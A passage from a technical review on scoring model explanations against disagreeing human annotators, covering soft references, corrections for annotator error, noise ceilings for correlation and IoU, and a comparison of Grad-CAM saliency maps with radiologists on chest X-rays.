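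At least three of the English areas appear to use a yes-or-no reference, because they are identical to those published in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025), which followed DeYoung and colleagues' measure. With such a reference, a model gets a perfect area if it ranks the six majority words of the immigration post first, in any order. It gets no extra credit for ranking "idiot", which one annotator marked, above "and", which nobody marked.

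Muscato and colleagues' results do not consistently support their conclusion that both hard and soft measures favour softer references. In Portuguese, SRA trained on majority rationales scored highest on all three plausibility measures. In English, training on a soft reference gave the best token F1 and area, but training on random words gave the best IoU F1. A high IoU F1 is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the annotators' range of views.

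The models in the English comparison also differ in more than the reference. The scores for SRA trained on majority rationales match Eilertsen and colleagues' averages over five random seeds, with attention taken from a single marker that represents the whole post. Muscato and colleagues ran their new set-ups with one fixed seed and found that averaging attention over all positions worked best in English. The advantage of the soft reference could therefore come partly from averaging attention.

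Some set-ups that should be almost the same also scored very differently. When there are two annotators, a word that only one of them marked has exactly half the votes. Eilertsen and colleagues include such words in the majority reference, which makes it identical to the union. If Muscato and colleagues followed the same rule in Portuguese, SRA learned from the same reference in two set-ups but had IoU F1 scores of 0.716 and 0.321.

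The two soft objectives raise a similar doubt. "Soft loss" appears to mean soft cross-entropy, which equals KL divergence plus a term that the model cannot change. If the weights were on the same scale, the two should train nearly identical models, yet their IoU F1 scores in Portuguese were 0.105 and 0.429. Eilertsen and colleagues' five English runs had a standard deviation of 0.005, so different seeds alone probably don't explain a gap this large. Some other difference between the set-ups seems to matter more than the reference.

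The results for labels support the paper's conclusion a little better. Soft labels brought SRA's predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' votes, reducing the divergence from about 0.18 to 0.12 in English and from 0.06 to 0.05 in Portuguese. For MRP, the majority labels did slightly better in both languages. GleasonXAI's soft labels helped most where the pathologists often had no majority, and two annotators give a model much less disagreement to learn from. A better test would use the same attention-extraction method throughout, repeat every set-up with several seeds and score the explanations directly against the soft reference.

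### Separating different views from mistakes

A soft reference preserves annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions. If one annotator in three highlights a word by accident, the word gets the same weight as one that a third of annotators consider evidence. Asking annotators to repeat the task can help separate accidental highlights from real opinions.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate each annotator's primary label, which is the answer that person would give most often if they could judge the same item many times without remembering it. Suppose an annotator departs from this answer with probability p each time. For a yes-or-no question, two readings differ if exactly one of them departs from it, so the rate of self-contradiction is

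r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The method then corrects the share of annotators who gave each answer:

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

and sets negative results to zero. Few annotators repeat every item, so Gordon and colleagues estimated r from groups of items with similar levels of disagreement.

In their example, six of ten annotators call an online comment toxic and four do not. On comments with a similar split, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18. Correcting for this changes the shares to 65% and 35%, so most of the disagreement appears to be stable. If p were the same for a comment with one dissenter in ten, the correction would remove the dissent and give the same result as a majority vote.

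To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Using only one label per annotator, the correction moved an accuracy estimate 27.4% closer to the value based on these primary labels, so most of the gap remained.

The same calculation could apply to highlights, although Gordon and colleagues tested it only on labels. One of three annotators marked "idiot" in the immigration post, so the word's observed share is 0.33. If annotators changed their minds about 10% of such words on a second reading, the corrected share would be 0.31, and if they changed their minds about 40%, it would be 0.13. The calculation would be harder to apply to pixels, because shifting an outline slightly changes many neighbouring pixels at once.

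Repeat readings cannot reveal a mistake that an annotator makes every time. A radiologist who always mistakes a certain kind of scar for a nodule will give the same wrong answer twice, so the error will look like a stable view. Asking annotators for their reasons can expose such mistakes, because other people can judge whether the reasons make sense.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* with language inference, where annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, each of them judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

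| Labels kept | Reasons accepted | Different labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own authors still accepted the reason | 88.6% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those whose reason at least two of the other three accepted | 82.8% | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues found at least one error, by their definition, in 37.6% of the pairs. Many pairs still had more than one label after the checks, so the original disagreement included both errors and differences that the checks did not remove. The rise in alpha is weaker evidence, because removing rejected labels tends to raise agreement among the rest. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the figures do not describe typical text.

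The two checks can conflict. In one case, the two statements were that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents and that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for the label, while two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is therefore an error by the first annotator's judgement but valid by the majority of the others, even though a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum.

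The reasons can also reveal differences behind a shared label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe LiveNLI, a 2023 dataset of 122 language inference items, in which annotators sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write reasons and then validate them, in order to find annotation errors automatically. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding errors, but people did better.

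In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr judgements to see whether it was reasonable to assume a single right answer. They consider the assumption defensible if disagreement comes mainly from items that confuse everyone. They recommend keeping the individual views if disagreement comes from stable differences between people, or from particular pairs who consistently accept each other's reasons.

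Of the variation that Chew and colleagues' model attributed to a source, about 49% came from the person judging, 40% from the item, 10% from particular combinations of author and judge, and 1% from the author. They conclude that individual views describe these data better than one shared truth.

The evidence for this is weaker than the 49% suggests. One judge may be stricter than another without holding a different view of the statements, and there were only four judges. The combinations of author and judge are more relevant, but they include people judging their own reasons, which could account for some of the 10%. Chew and colleagues also warn that annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, or because specialists form one group and novices another. Stable disagreement therefore does not show that both sides are right.

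### When merging is right

Merging makes sense when the question has one answer and the annotators differ mainly because of independent slips. Whether this holds depends on the task. After Gordon and colleagues' correction, the majority answer matched 99.7% of annotators' primary labels for the meaning of an ambiguous word, but only 62.6% for the credibility of news articles, where merging would discard more than a third of the opinions.

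When unclear instructions cause the disagreement, it can be better to fix the instructions and repeat the annotation. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in three languages, did this for the words its annotators highlighted. The three annotators for each post attended further guidance sessions and annotated the data again, which raised their agreement. But guidance can also teach annotators to repeat the organisers' view, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that the instructions became clearer. Keeping the first round of annotations would let other researchers see what changed.

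A majority vote is most harmful when the minority has noticed something real, as sometimes happened with the tiny signs of eye disease in Krause and colleagues' study. A soft reference does not solve this problem, because if only one specialist in three sees a real bulge in a blood vessel, the bulge gets a weight of one third and an explanation that fully highlights it is still penalized. Discussion or a sharper image can settle whether the bulge is there, and researchers should then use that answer as the reference.

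Hate speech raises the same problem when only one annotator recognises a coded insult. Muscato and colleagues argue that imposing a majority view risks silencing the people best placed to notice subtle harm. Keeping that annotator's highlight at a third of full weight is better than deleting it, but the others may accept it once they read what the word means. Asking them to judge the reason, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, gives a correct minority a chance to persuade the rest without requiring everyone to agree on which words to highlight.

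## How high could a perfect explanation score against noisy annotators?

A perfect explanation can match annotators better than they match each other when their mistakes are independent. Its score against one annotator is lowered only by that person's mistakes, while agreement between two annotators is lowered by the mistakes of both. Yet researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a machine can reach. Mittmann and colleagues, for example, write that agreement between their pathologists "induced an upper limit" on the performance of GleasonXAI. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound for a classifier.

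"Perfect" here means the explanation marks exactly the evidence the annotators are trying to mark. Such an explanation could still be wrong about what the model used.

### Why human agreement is not the limit

Suppose again that each annotator is right on 80% of patches and that their mistakes are independent, so any two agree on 68%. Suppose also that half of the patches contain evidence, and that the annotators are equally accurate on patches with and without it. A perfect explanation agrees with an annotator whenever that annotator is right, so it scores 80% against a single annotator. Against a majority vote of three annotators, it scores 89.6%, because the vote is right on 89.6% of patches.

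| Comparison | Observed agreement | Kappa | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 68.0% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| One annotator and the majority of three others | 73.8% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Perfect explanation and one annotator | 80.0% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Perfect explanation and the majority of three | 89.6% | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The ceiling therefore depends on the reference as well as the annotators. An explanation that scored 75% against single annotators would be right on about 92% of patches. Its score would be seven points above the annotators' agreement with each other and five points below the ceiling.

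In this balanced example, a researcher can work out the ceiling from the agreement alone. If each annotator is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 68% between annotators gives a = 0.80. Kappa here equals 2 × agreement − 1, so the perfect explanation's kappa against one annotator (0.60) is the square root of the annotators' kappa with each other (0.36). The ceiling for graded maps includes the same square root.

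### Machines that beat human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the claim to its source. They listed six papers on language processing that state it outright, but neither they nor a professional literature search service found any work that established it. They also found 20 systems, described in six papers, whose scores exceeded the agreement between annotators. The tasks included recognising medical terms in clinical notes and finding heart attacks in patient records. Median human agreement was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.836.

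The search was for counterexamples, so it does not show how common they are. Some of them also only had to exceed a low level of agreement between people. In a study of lie detection in court recordings, for example, kappa between people ranged from 0.01 to 0.20.

Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 cases are not just noise, because human agreement and system scores were strongly correlated (0.81). This argument is weak, since choosing only systems that beat human agreement creates a correlation by itself. If both scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping only the pairs where the system scored higher would produce a correlation of 0.5.

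Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim in simulations, where they could control the noise. Two simulated annotators saw one number for each case and were more likely to answer yes when it was higher. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 cases, with each annotator labelling half. The model and both annotators then labelled 100 new cases.

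Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16. The annotators answered almost at random when the number was close to the middle, whereas the model always gave the more likely answer.

Richie and colleagues then varied four conditions. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, made them more consistent, hid from the model a second number that the annotators used, and added randomness to the model's answers. The model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. All eight failures occurred when the model lacked the second number, and in seven of them its answers were also random to some degree. The eighth failure, with no randomness added to the model's answers, occurred when the second number mattered most and the annotators were very consistent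 and shared the same threshold.

The model's lead grew as the annotators' thresholds moved apart, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. A model can therefore beat human agreement by learning a position between the annotators, which is not necessarily the right answer. Most explanation methods lack this model's main advantage because they never learn from human annotations.

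Human agreement still predicts how difficult a task is. Among the systems in Boguslav and Cohen's data that did not beat human agreement, median human agreement was 0.76 and the median system score was 0.59. *SemClinBr*, a paper on a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes earlier researchers who also say that agreement between annotators indicates how hard a recognition task is but sets no upper bound on a system's score.

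### A ceiling for graded maps

Many studies average several annotators' marks into a graded map and correlate the explanation with it, pixel by pixel. To find the ceiling, treat the averaged map as a sum of two parts:

reference = target + noise

The target is the map that the annotators would produce on average if there were infinitely many of them. The reliability of the reference is the share of its variance that comes from the target. If the noise is unrelated to the target, the covariance between the target and the reference is just the variance of the target. The correlation of a perfect map with the reference is therefore

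ceiling = variance of target / (SD of target × SD of reference) = √reliability

where SD is the standard deviation. This is a special case of the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Dividing an observed correlation by √reliability estimates what it would have been with a noise-free reference.

The reliability itself can be measured, because two independent panels of the same size have only the target in common, and so the correlation between their maps equals the reliability. Researchers rarely have a second panel. Instead, they split their annotators into random halves, correlate the two half-panel maps and average the result over many splits. Each half is noisier than the full panel, so this correlation, r, is too low. Averaging k times as many annotators divides the variance of the noise by k, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

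reliability with k times as many annotators = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For going from half a panel to a full one, k is 2 and the formula becomes 2r / (1 + r).

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe street scenes looked. The correlation between half-panels was 0.356, so the full panel's reliability was 0.525. The square root of this is 0.72, although the paper gives a slightly higher ceiling of 0.737. It also estimates that a single rating has a reliability of 0.138. The formulas then give these ceilings for panels of different sizes:

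| Ratings per image | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A model that correlated at 0.50 with the ratings would therefore be close to its ceiling with three ratings per image but far from it with 100.

Researchers often skip one or both steps and use the correlation between half-panels as the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a common mistake, because reliability limits the share of variance a model can explain (R²), not its correlation. With a reliability of 0.80, a perfect map explains 80% of the variance in the reference and correlates with it at √0.80 ≈ 0.89. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) quotes a formula that contains the square root but plots the raw correlation between halves of the human data as the ceiling.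 *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* applies both steps and sets the ceiling to zero when the two halves correlate negatively.

If retraining the same network changes its saliency maps, the maps also have a reliability below 1. In this case, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the ceiling √(human reliability × model reliability). Dividing a method's score by this lower ceiling helps judge what the method could achieve if its maps were stable. But a doctor sees one map from one network, so the adjusted score would hide instability that affects the doctor.

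### The ClickMe maps

A large collection of human maps shows how much these corrections matter. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, built an online game called ClickMe. A player saw a photograph labelled with its category, such as an animal's name, and painted over the parts most informative for recognising it. A neural network saw only the painted parts, and the player scored points if the network recognised the object within seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 photographs, or about 2.4 maps per photograph.

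Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the averaged ClickMe maps with saliency maps from 84 networks. They split the players into halves 1,000 times and found a mean correlation of 0.66 between the two halves' maps. They then divided each network's correlation with the human maps by 0.66 to get its alignment with humans. Their best ordinary network, DenseNet121, was 38% aligned. A vision transformer network's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% after they trained it to match the human maps.

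Dividing by 0.66 leaves out both the Spearman–Brown formula and the square root. The formula gives the full pool a reliability of 2 × 0.66 / 1.66 = 0.80, so the ceiling on a perfect explanation's score is √0.80 = 0.89.

| Map | Raw correlation | Share of 0.66 | Share of the 0.89 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer before training on human maps | 0.19 | 29% | 21% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.25 | 38% | 28% |
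| Vision transformer after training on human maps | 0.48 | 73% | 54% |
| Hypothetical map | 0.50 | 76% | 56% |
| Perfect map | 0.89 | 135% | 100% |

Fel and colleagues divided every score by the same number, so this doesn't change the order of the networks or the main finding that the most accurate networks had become less aligned with people. But the percentages make the networks look closer to humans than they are, and a perfect map would be 135% aligned.

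The figure of 0.66 compares half of the players with the other half, while the networks were compared with the average of all the players, so 0.66 is not quite a human benchmark either. A new group half the size of the pool should correlate with that average at √(0.66 × 0.80), or about 0.72.

The ceiling of 0.89 assumes that players' errors are independent, unrelated to the target and about equally large. It is also approximate, because the formulas are for ordinary (Pearson) correlation and Fel and colleagues used rank correlation. Averaging over photographs before applying the formulas raises the ceiling. If half of the photographs had a split-half correlation of 0.32 and half had 1.00, the mean would still be 0.66, but the separate ceilings would be 0.70 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.85. Each photograph also had so few maps that many halves may have contained only one, and an odd number of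 maps cannot be split equally.

### Scoring against one annotator at a time

Some researchers score a model against each person separately and average the results. This is common in neuroscience, where *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes it for tables that record how differently the brain responds to each pair of images. The ceiling is lower than when the model is scored against the average of everyone's data, because each person's data are noisier.

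*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains how to bracket this ceiling between two estimates. The upper bound is the score of the table that scores best against all the participants. When the score is a correlation, that table is essentially the group average, so *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* correlates each participant with the average of everyone. This estimate is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. The lower bound comes from correlating each participant with the average of the others. It is too low because that average is still noisy, while a perfect model is not.

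The same method works for annotators' maps. Suppose any two annotators' maps correlate at ρ and there are n annotators. If the noise is independent, then

upper bound = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

lower bound = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/(n − 1))

and the true ceiling is √ρ. With ρ = 0.36, the true ceiling is 0.60 and the bounds are:

| Annotators | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
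| 50 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With three annotators, an explanation that correlates with them at 0.50 on average reaches 115% of the noise ceiling's lower bound but only 66% of its upper bound. Its true share of the ceiling is 83%. A paper that reports only "percent of the noise ceiling" can therefore make the same explanation look excellent or mediocre, depending on which bound it uses.

If the annotators agree only by chance, ρ is zero and the upper bound is 1/√n. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) notes that this bound would be 0.128 for its 61 participants, so it reports scores relative to the lower bound. With three annotators who marked at random, the upper bound would be 0.58.

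That paper also checked its result with the correction for attenuation. The group average had a reliability of 0.732, and the best vision model correlated with it at 0.390, so the corrected correlation is 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456. The model's score was 51% relative to the lower bound. The two figures are close because having 61 participants keeps the bounds fairly tight.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that the data cannot rule out a model that does not score significantly below the ceiling, and that finding the model's remaining faults would take more data. With a small panel and a lot of noise, many poor explanations could pass this test.

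### Simulating the ceiling for IoU

The square-root rule does not apply to IoU, which depends on the size and shape of the region as well as on the noise. A researcher can simulate the annotators instead:

1. Choose a true region.
2. Draw outlines around it with errors like those of the real annotators.
3. Merge the outlines in the same way as in the real study.
4. Score the true region against the merged reference.
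5. Repeat many times and average the scores.

The simulated annotators should agree with each other about as well as the real ones did. Otherwise the simulation describes a different panel.

Suppose a lesion is a circle, and each annotator draws a circle with the right centre but a radius up to 2 millimetres too small or too large, with every error in that range equally likely. This case is simple enough to solve exactly.

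| Comparison | IoU, lesion radius 10 mm | IoU, lesion radius 4 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| One annotator and the majority of three others | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Perfect outline and one annotator | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Perfect outline and the majority of three | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The annotators are equally careful with both lesions, but the ceiling against a majority vote falls from 0.86 for the large lesion to 0.70 for the small one. A single ceiling for a dataset would be too high for its small lesions and too low for its large ones.

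In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) proposed using simulation to find the highest believable score on any measure. Foley's example was 343 web pages that annotators had rated from clearly non-controversial to very controversial. Foley ran 10,000 simulations for each of six combinations of assumptions. In one, the simulated system copied a randomly chosen annotator's rating for each page and was scored against the average rating. In another, the system flipped the right answer as often as annotators disagreed overall.

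The median area under the ROC curve was 0.89 with the first set of assumptions and 0.64 with the second. The best published system had scored 0.856, and Foley concluded that nobody should believe further improvements on these pages without more annotations.

That conclusion is too strong, because Foley simulated human annotators, not a perfect system. Even the most generous simulation gives the score of somebody who makes ordinary human mistakes, which could be well below the ceiling. The least generous one gives a score below the first published system's 0.743, so it cannot be a limit. Foley's ranges do show how uncertain a score is on a small dataset. With the first set of assumptions, 90% of the simulated scores fell between 0.862 and 0.917, so an improvement of one or two points could easily be luck.

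### What breaks these ceilings

All these methods treat only the differences between annotators as noise, so a shared bias raises the ceiling without making the reference more accurate. Suppose 50% of the variance in an averaged map comes from the real evidence, 30% from a habit all the annotators share, and 20% from individual noise. The reliability is then 0.80, and the calculated ceiling is √0.80 = 0.89. But an explanation that marked only the real evidence would correlate with the reference at √0.50 = 0.71, and any map that scored higher would have to copy some of the habit.

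ClickMe players tended to paint near the centre of the photograph. Fel and colleagues averaged the maps over all photographs and compared this generic map with each individual map. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the individual maps better than the generic map did, even though it contains no information about the particular photograph. Objects are often in the centre, so the tendency is partly justified, but some of the 0.66 correlation between players must come from it. Reporting the generic map's score next to the ceiling would also give readers a baseline.

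Lasting differences of view cause the opposite problem, since the formulas treat them as noise that more annotators would remove. Suppose half of a large panel always marks the dense fluid at the bottom of an effusion, the other half always marks its upper edge, and the two patterns are uncorrelated. Random halves of the panel contain both views in nearly equal numbers, so their averages agree almost perfectly and the ceiling is close to 1. An explanation that exactly matches one view correlates with the panel average at only 0.71, so it appears to have missed something even though half of the panel would have marked the same pixels.

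*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) found a difference that could be of this kind in an earlier version of the ClickMe game, which two people played together. Pairs who needed few marks to recognise an object produced visibly different maps from pairs who needed many, and the efficient players agreed with each other more. Averaging the two groups would hide the difference, and the ceiling would depend on how many efficient players took part.

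Human agreement is not a safe lower limit for a perfect explanation's score either, because consistent differences between annotators can push agreement above that score. Suppose the true radius of a lesion is 10 millimetres, but half of the radiologists always draw it at 9 and the other half always draw it at 11. Two radiologists chosen at random have an average IoU of 0.83, because half of the pairs draw identical circles. The perfect outline matches nobody's exactly, and its average IoU with the radiologists is 0.82.

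A small panel makes the ceiling uncertain. In Mittmann and colleagues' study, kappa for comedonecrosis ranged from −0.05 to 0.85 across groups of three pathologists. If the square root of kappa is used as a rough ceiling on the score against one annotator, that ceiling would range from zero to 0.92. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by resampling both the annotators and the images, but resampling three people cannot reveal views that none of them holds.

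### What agreement alone reveals about accuracy

The 80% accuracy in the yes-or-no example was an assumption, and in practice nobody knows how often annotators are right. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derived limits on accuracy that need only agreement rates. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If one annotator's being right does not make the other less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. It follows that

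average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

A machine's agreement with the merged human labels is a lower limit on its accuracy if, when the merged label is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. When this lower limit is above the humans' upper limit, we can conclude that the machine is more accurate than the average annotator without knowing the true answers.

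In the yes-or-no example, human accuracy can be at most √0.68 = 82.5%, and a perfect explanation agrees with the vote 89.6% of the time, so it passes. A method has to be right on about 91% of patches to pass, even though any method above 80% is more accurate than the annotators. The strict version of the proof also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. With three annotators, this raises the human limit to 88.7%, and a method would need to be 99% accurate to pass.

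Xu and colleagues applied the test to published language models. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the strict limit for humans was 96.0% and the best model scored 97.1%. In language inference, the limit was 90.4% and the best model scored 91.9%. After allowing for the number of test cases, they were 62% confident that the film review model beat the average annotator and over 99.9% confident that the language inference model did. No model passed on a version of the film review task with five grades of opinion.

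These confidence levels are valid only if the assumption about repeated mistakes holds. Models that learn from human labels can also learn human mistakes, which would make agreement with people look like accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the assumption held on computer-generated images, where annotators and networks had to find the most common colour or shape. But the known contents of these images could serve as training labels, so the networks had no human mistakes to copy. The paper sensibly recommends collecting a small set of true answers to test the assumption on each new task.

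The limits are also of little use when the evidence covers a small part of an image. In the earlier example of a rare finding in an image of 100 patches, two annotators agreed on 92% of patches but on only 2 of the 10 that either had marked. The upper limit on their accuracy is √0.92, or 96%, which is high mostly because neither marked the other 90 patches.

### When a higher score means a worse explanation

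*Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (Kofler, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) describes peak ground truth, the point beyond which a closer match with the reference no longer means better real-world performance. This point exists because the reference contains mistakes, all of which a model would have to reproduce to match it completely.

They suggest inter-observer agreement as a lower limit for this point and intra-observer agreement as an upper limit. In their view, a model has started to fit noise if it matches the reference better than annotators match their own earlier readings. They also warn that systematic mistakes raise both limits.

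The idea of a peak is sound, but an upper limit based on annotators' agreement with themselves can be too low. If the annotators in the yes-or-no example make fresh, independent mistakes on a second reading, each agrees with their own first reading on 68% of patches, yet a perfect explanation scores 80% against one reading without fitting any noise. Richie and colleagues make the same point about their first simulation. Because their two annotators followed identical rules, the results also describe one annotator who labels everything twice, and the model scored higher than that person's agreement with themselves.

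Against the majority vote of three annotators, a perfect explanation scores 89.6%. On a test of 1,000 independent patches, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a score of 91% could be luck, especially if the researchers tried many methods and reported the best. Luck could not plausibly account for 95%. The vote is wrong on 10.4% of patches, so an explanation that scores 95% must repeat at least half of those mistakes. It would be wrong on at least 5.4% of patches and still outscore the perfect explanation by more than five points.

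## How do saliency maps compare with radiologists once their disagreement is counted?

On chest X-rays, saliency maps usually match a radiologist's outline less closely than a second radiologist's outline does. The gap is wide for small lesions and narrow for enlarged hearts. For a few findings, the maps do better than the radiologists on at least one measure.

The main evidence comes from Saporta and colleagues, who built the first human benchmark for outlines of many different findings on chest X-rays.

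### The first human benchmark

The study used 668 X-rays of 500 patients at Stanford. Five radiologists had already agreed on which findings each X-ray showed. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years' experience, outlined ten of these findings as the reference. Three other radiologists, with 9 to 18 years' experience, then outlined the same findings under the same instructions and marked the one point that best represented each finding. The human benchmark is these three radiologists' score against the reference.

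Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference when applied to the DenseNet121 network, so they compared this combination with the radiologists in detail. They averaged the maps from several trained versions of the network, which raised the IoU for every finding, so a hospital that ran a single version would get somewhat worse maps.

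The map and the three radiologists faced the same X-rays, the same reference and the same measures, so their scores are directly comparable.

| Grad-CAM compared with the radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (95% confidence interval) | 24.0% lower (18.2–29.6) | 29.4% lower (23.1–35.5) |
| Gap for lung lesions | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
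| Findings with no significant difference | 3 | 3 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

These gaps are relative. If the radiologists' mean IoU had been 0.50, a gap of 24% would put Grad-CAM at 0.38.

The radiologists' highest IoU for any finding was 0.720, for enlarged hearts. If their outlines differed only in size, like the circles in the earlier simulation, a perfect outline would average an IoU of about 0.77 against one radiologist's outline. A map of an enlarged heart should then be judged against a ceiling of roughly 0.77 instead of 1.

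*Beyond Diagnosis* lists the hit rates for nine of the ten findings. The last column is for GPT-5, a language model that accepts images. It had to name the location on a grid.

| Finding | X-rays | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 10 | 100% | 39% | 20% |
| Enlarged heart | 175 | 97% | 90% | 72% |
| Widened space between the lungs | 297 | 96% | 82% | 90% |
| Atelectasis | 177 | 87% | 50% | 49% |
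| Lung lesion | 14 | 85% | 29% | 36% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 83 | 77% | 75% | 64% |
| Pleural effusion | 120 | 72% | 51% | 40% |
| Airspace opacity (any white patch in the lung) | 309 | 56% | 50% | 37% |
| Consolidation (a patch of lung filled with fluid or other material) | 35 | 51% | 74% | 40% |

The average gap between the radiologists and Grad-CAM depends on how one weights the findings. If each of the nine findings counts equally, the radiologists' mean hit rate is 80% and Grad-CAM's is 60%. If each X-ray counts equally, the figures are 80% and 66%, because Grad-CAM did worst on two findings that appear on only 24 X-rays between them. Weighting the findings equally suits a researcher who cares as much about rare findings as common ones, but it makes the average depend heavily on a few images.

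Grad-CAM had a lower IoU on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape, and it also fell further behind the radiologists on these. A radiologist who reviewed the maps noticed that they often merged separate spots into one large blob and spilled over anatomical borders. Coarse resolution probably explains much of this, since the maps started as 14 by 14 grids and the X-rays were about 2,000 pixels wide.

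A network can recognise an object almost perfectly while its saliency maps locate it poorly. For tubes, wires and pacemakers, the network's area under the ROC curve was 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU was only 0.163. Its hit rate was 36%, compared with over 90% for the radiologists.

The maps also matched the reference better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Part of this correlation is automatic because, for this analysis, the researchers blanked the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a chosen level, which gave those cases an IoU of zero.

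### When the map beats the radiologists

Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 128.1% higher than the radiologists' for consolidation, but for lung lesions it was only 24% of theirs. Since a saliency map can score higher than the radiologists, their score is useful for comparison but is not an upper limit.

Grad-CAM also had a significantly higher IoU for atelectasis. The hit rates suggest that the radiologists' low IoU had different causes for the two findings.

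For atelectasis, 87% of the radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline, compared with 50% of Grad-CAM's. The radiologists mostly agreed on where the collapsed tissue was but differed on its borders. In this situation, a vague saliency map can have a higher IoU than a careful outline. Suppose the reference is a strip 10 millimetres wide, and a second radiologist draws a strip of the same size, shifted 4 millimetres to the right. The two strips share 6 of the 14 millimetres they cover together, so their IoU is 0.43. A map that covers the reference strip and another 12 millimetres to its right has an IoU of 10/22, or 0.45. But only the second radiologist's strip has its middle inside the reference.

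For consolidation, about half of the radiologists' points fell outside the reference outline. They had chosen these points as the most representative, so small differences at the border are unlikely to explain that many misses. The two groups probably disagreed about which part of the lung was consolidated. Grad-CAM had a higher hit rate (74% against 51%), but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 35 X-rays, each rate has a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points.

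Two things could explain why Grad-CAM matched the reference better than the three benchmark radiologists did. First, a network trained on many thousands of X-rays may be more consistent than any single reader. Second, the network learned from Stanford's X-rays and their labels, so it may have picked up how doctors there use the word "consolidation", while the benchmark radiologists had learned to use it elsewhere. In that case, Grad-CAM's lead would reflect the choice of radiologists more than the quality of the map. Asking another Stanford radiologist to outline the same 35 X-rays would help to decide between these explanations.

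Either way, a low human score is a reason to be cautious about the reference, but it doesn't mean a map with the same score is good enough. A map that only matched the radiologists on consolidation would put its strongest point outside the reference about half the time.

### How fair was the comparison?

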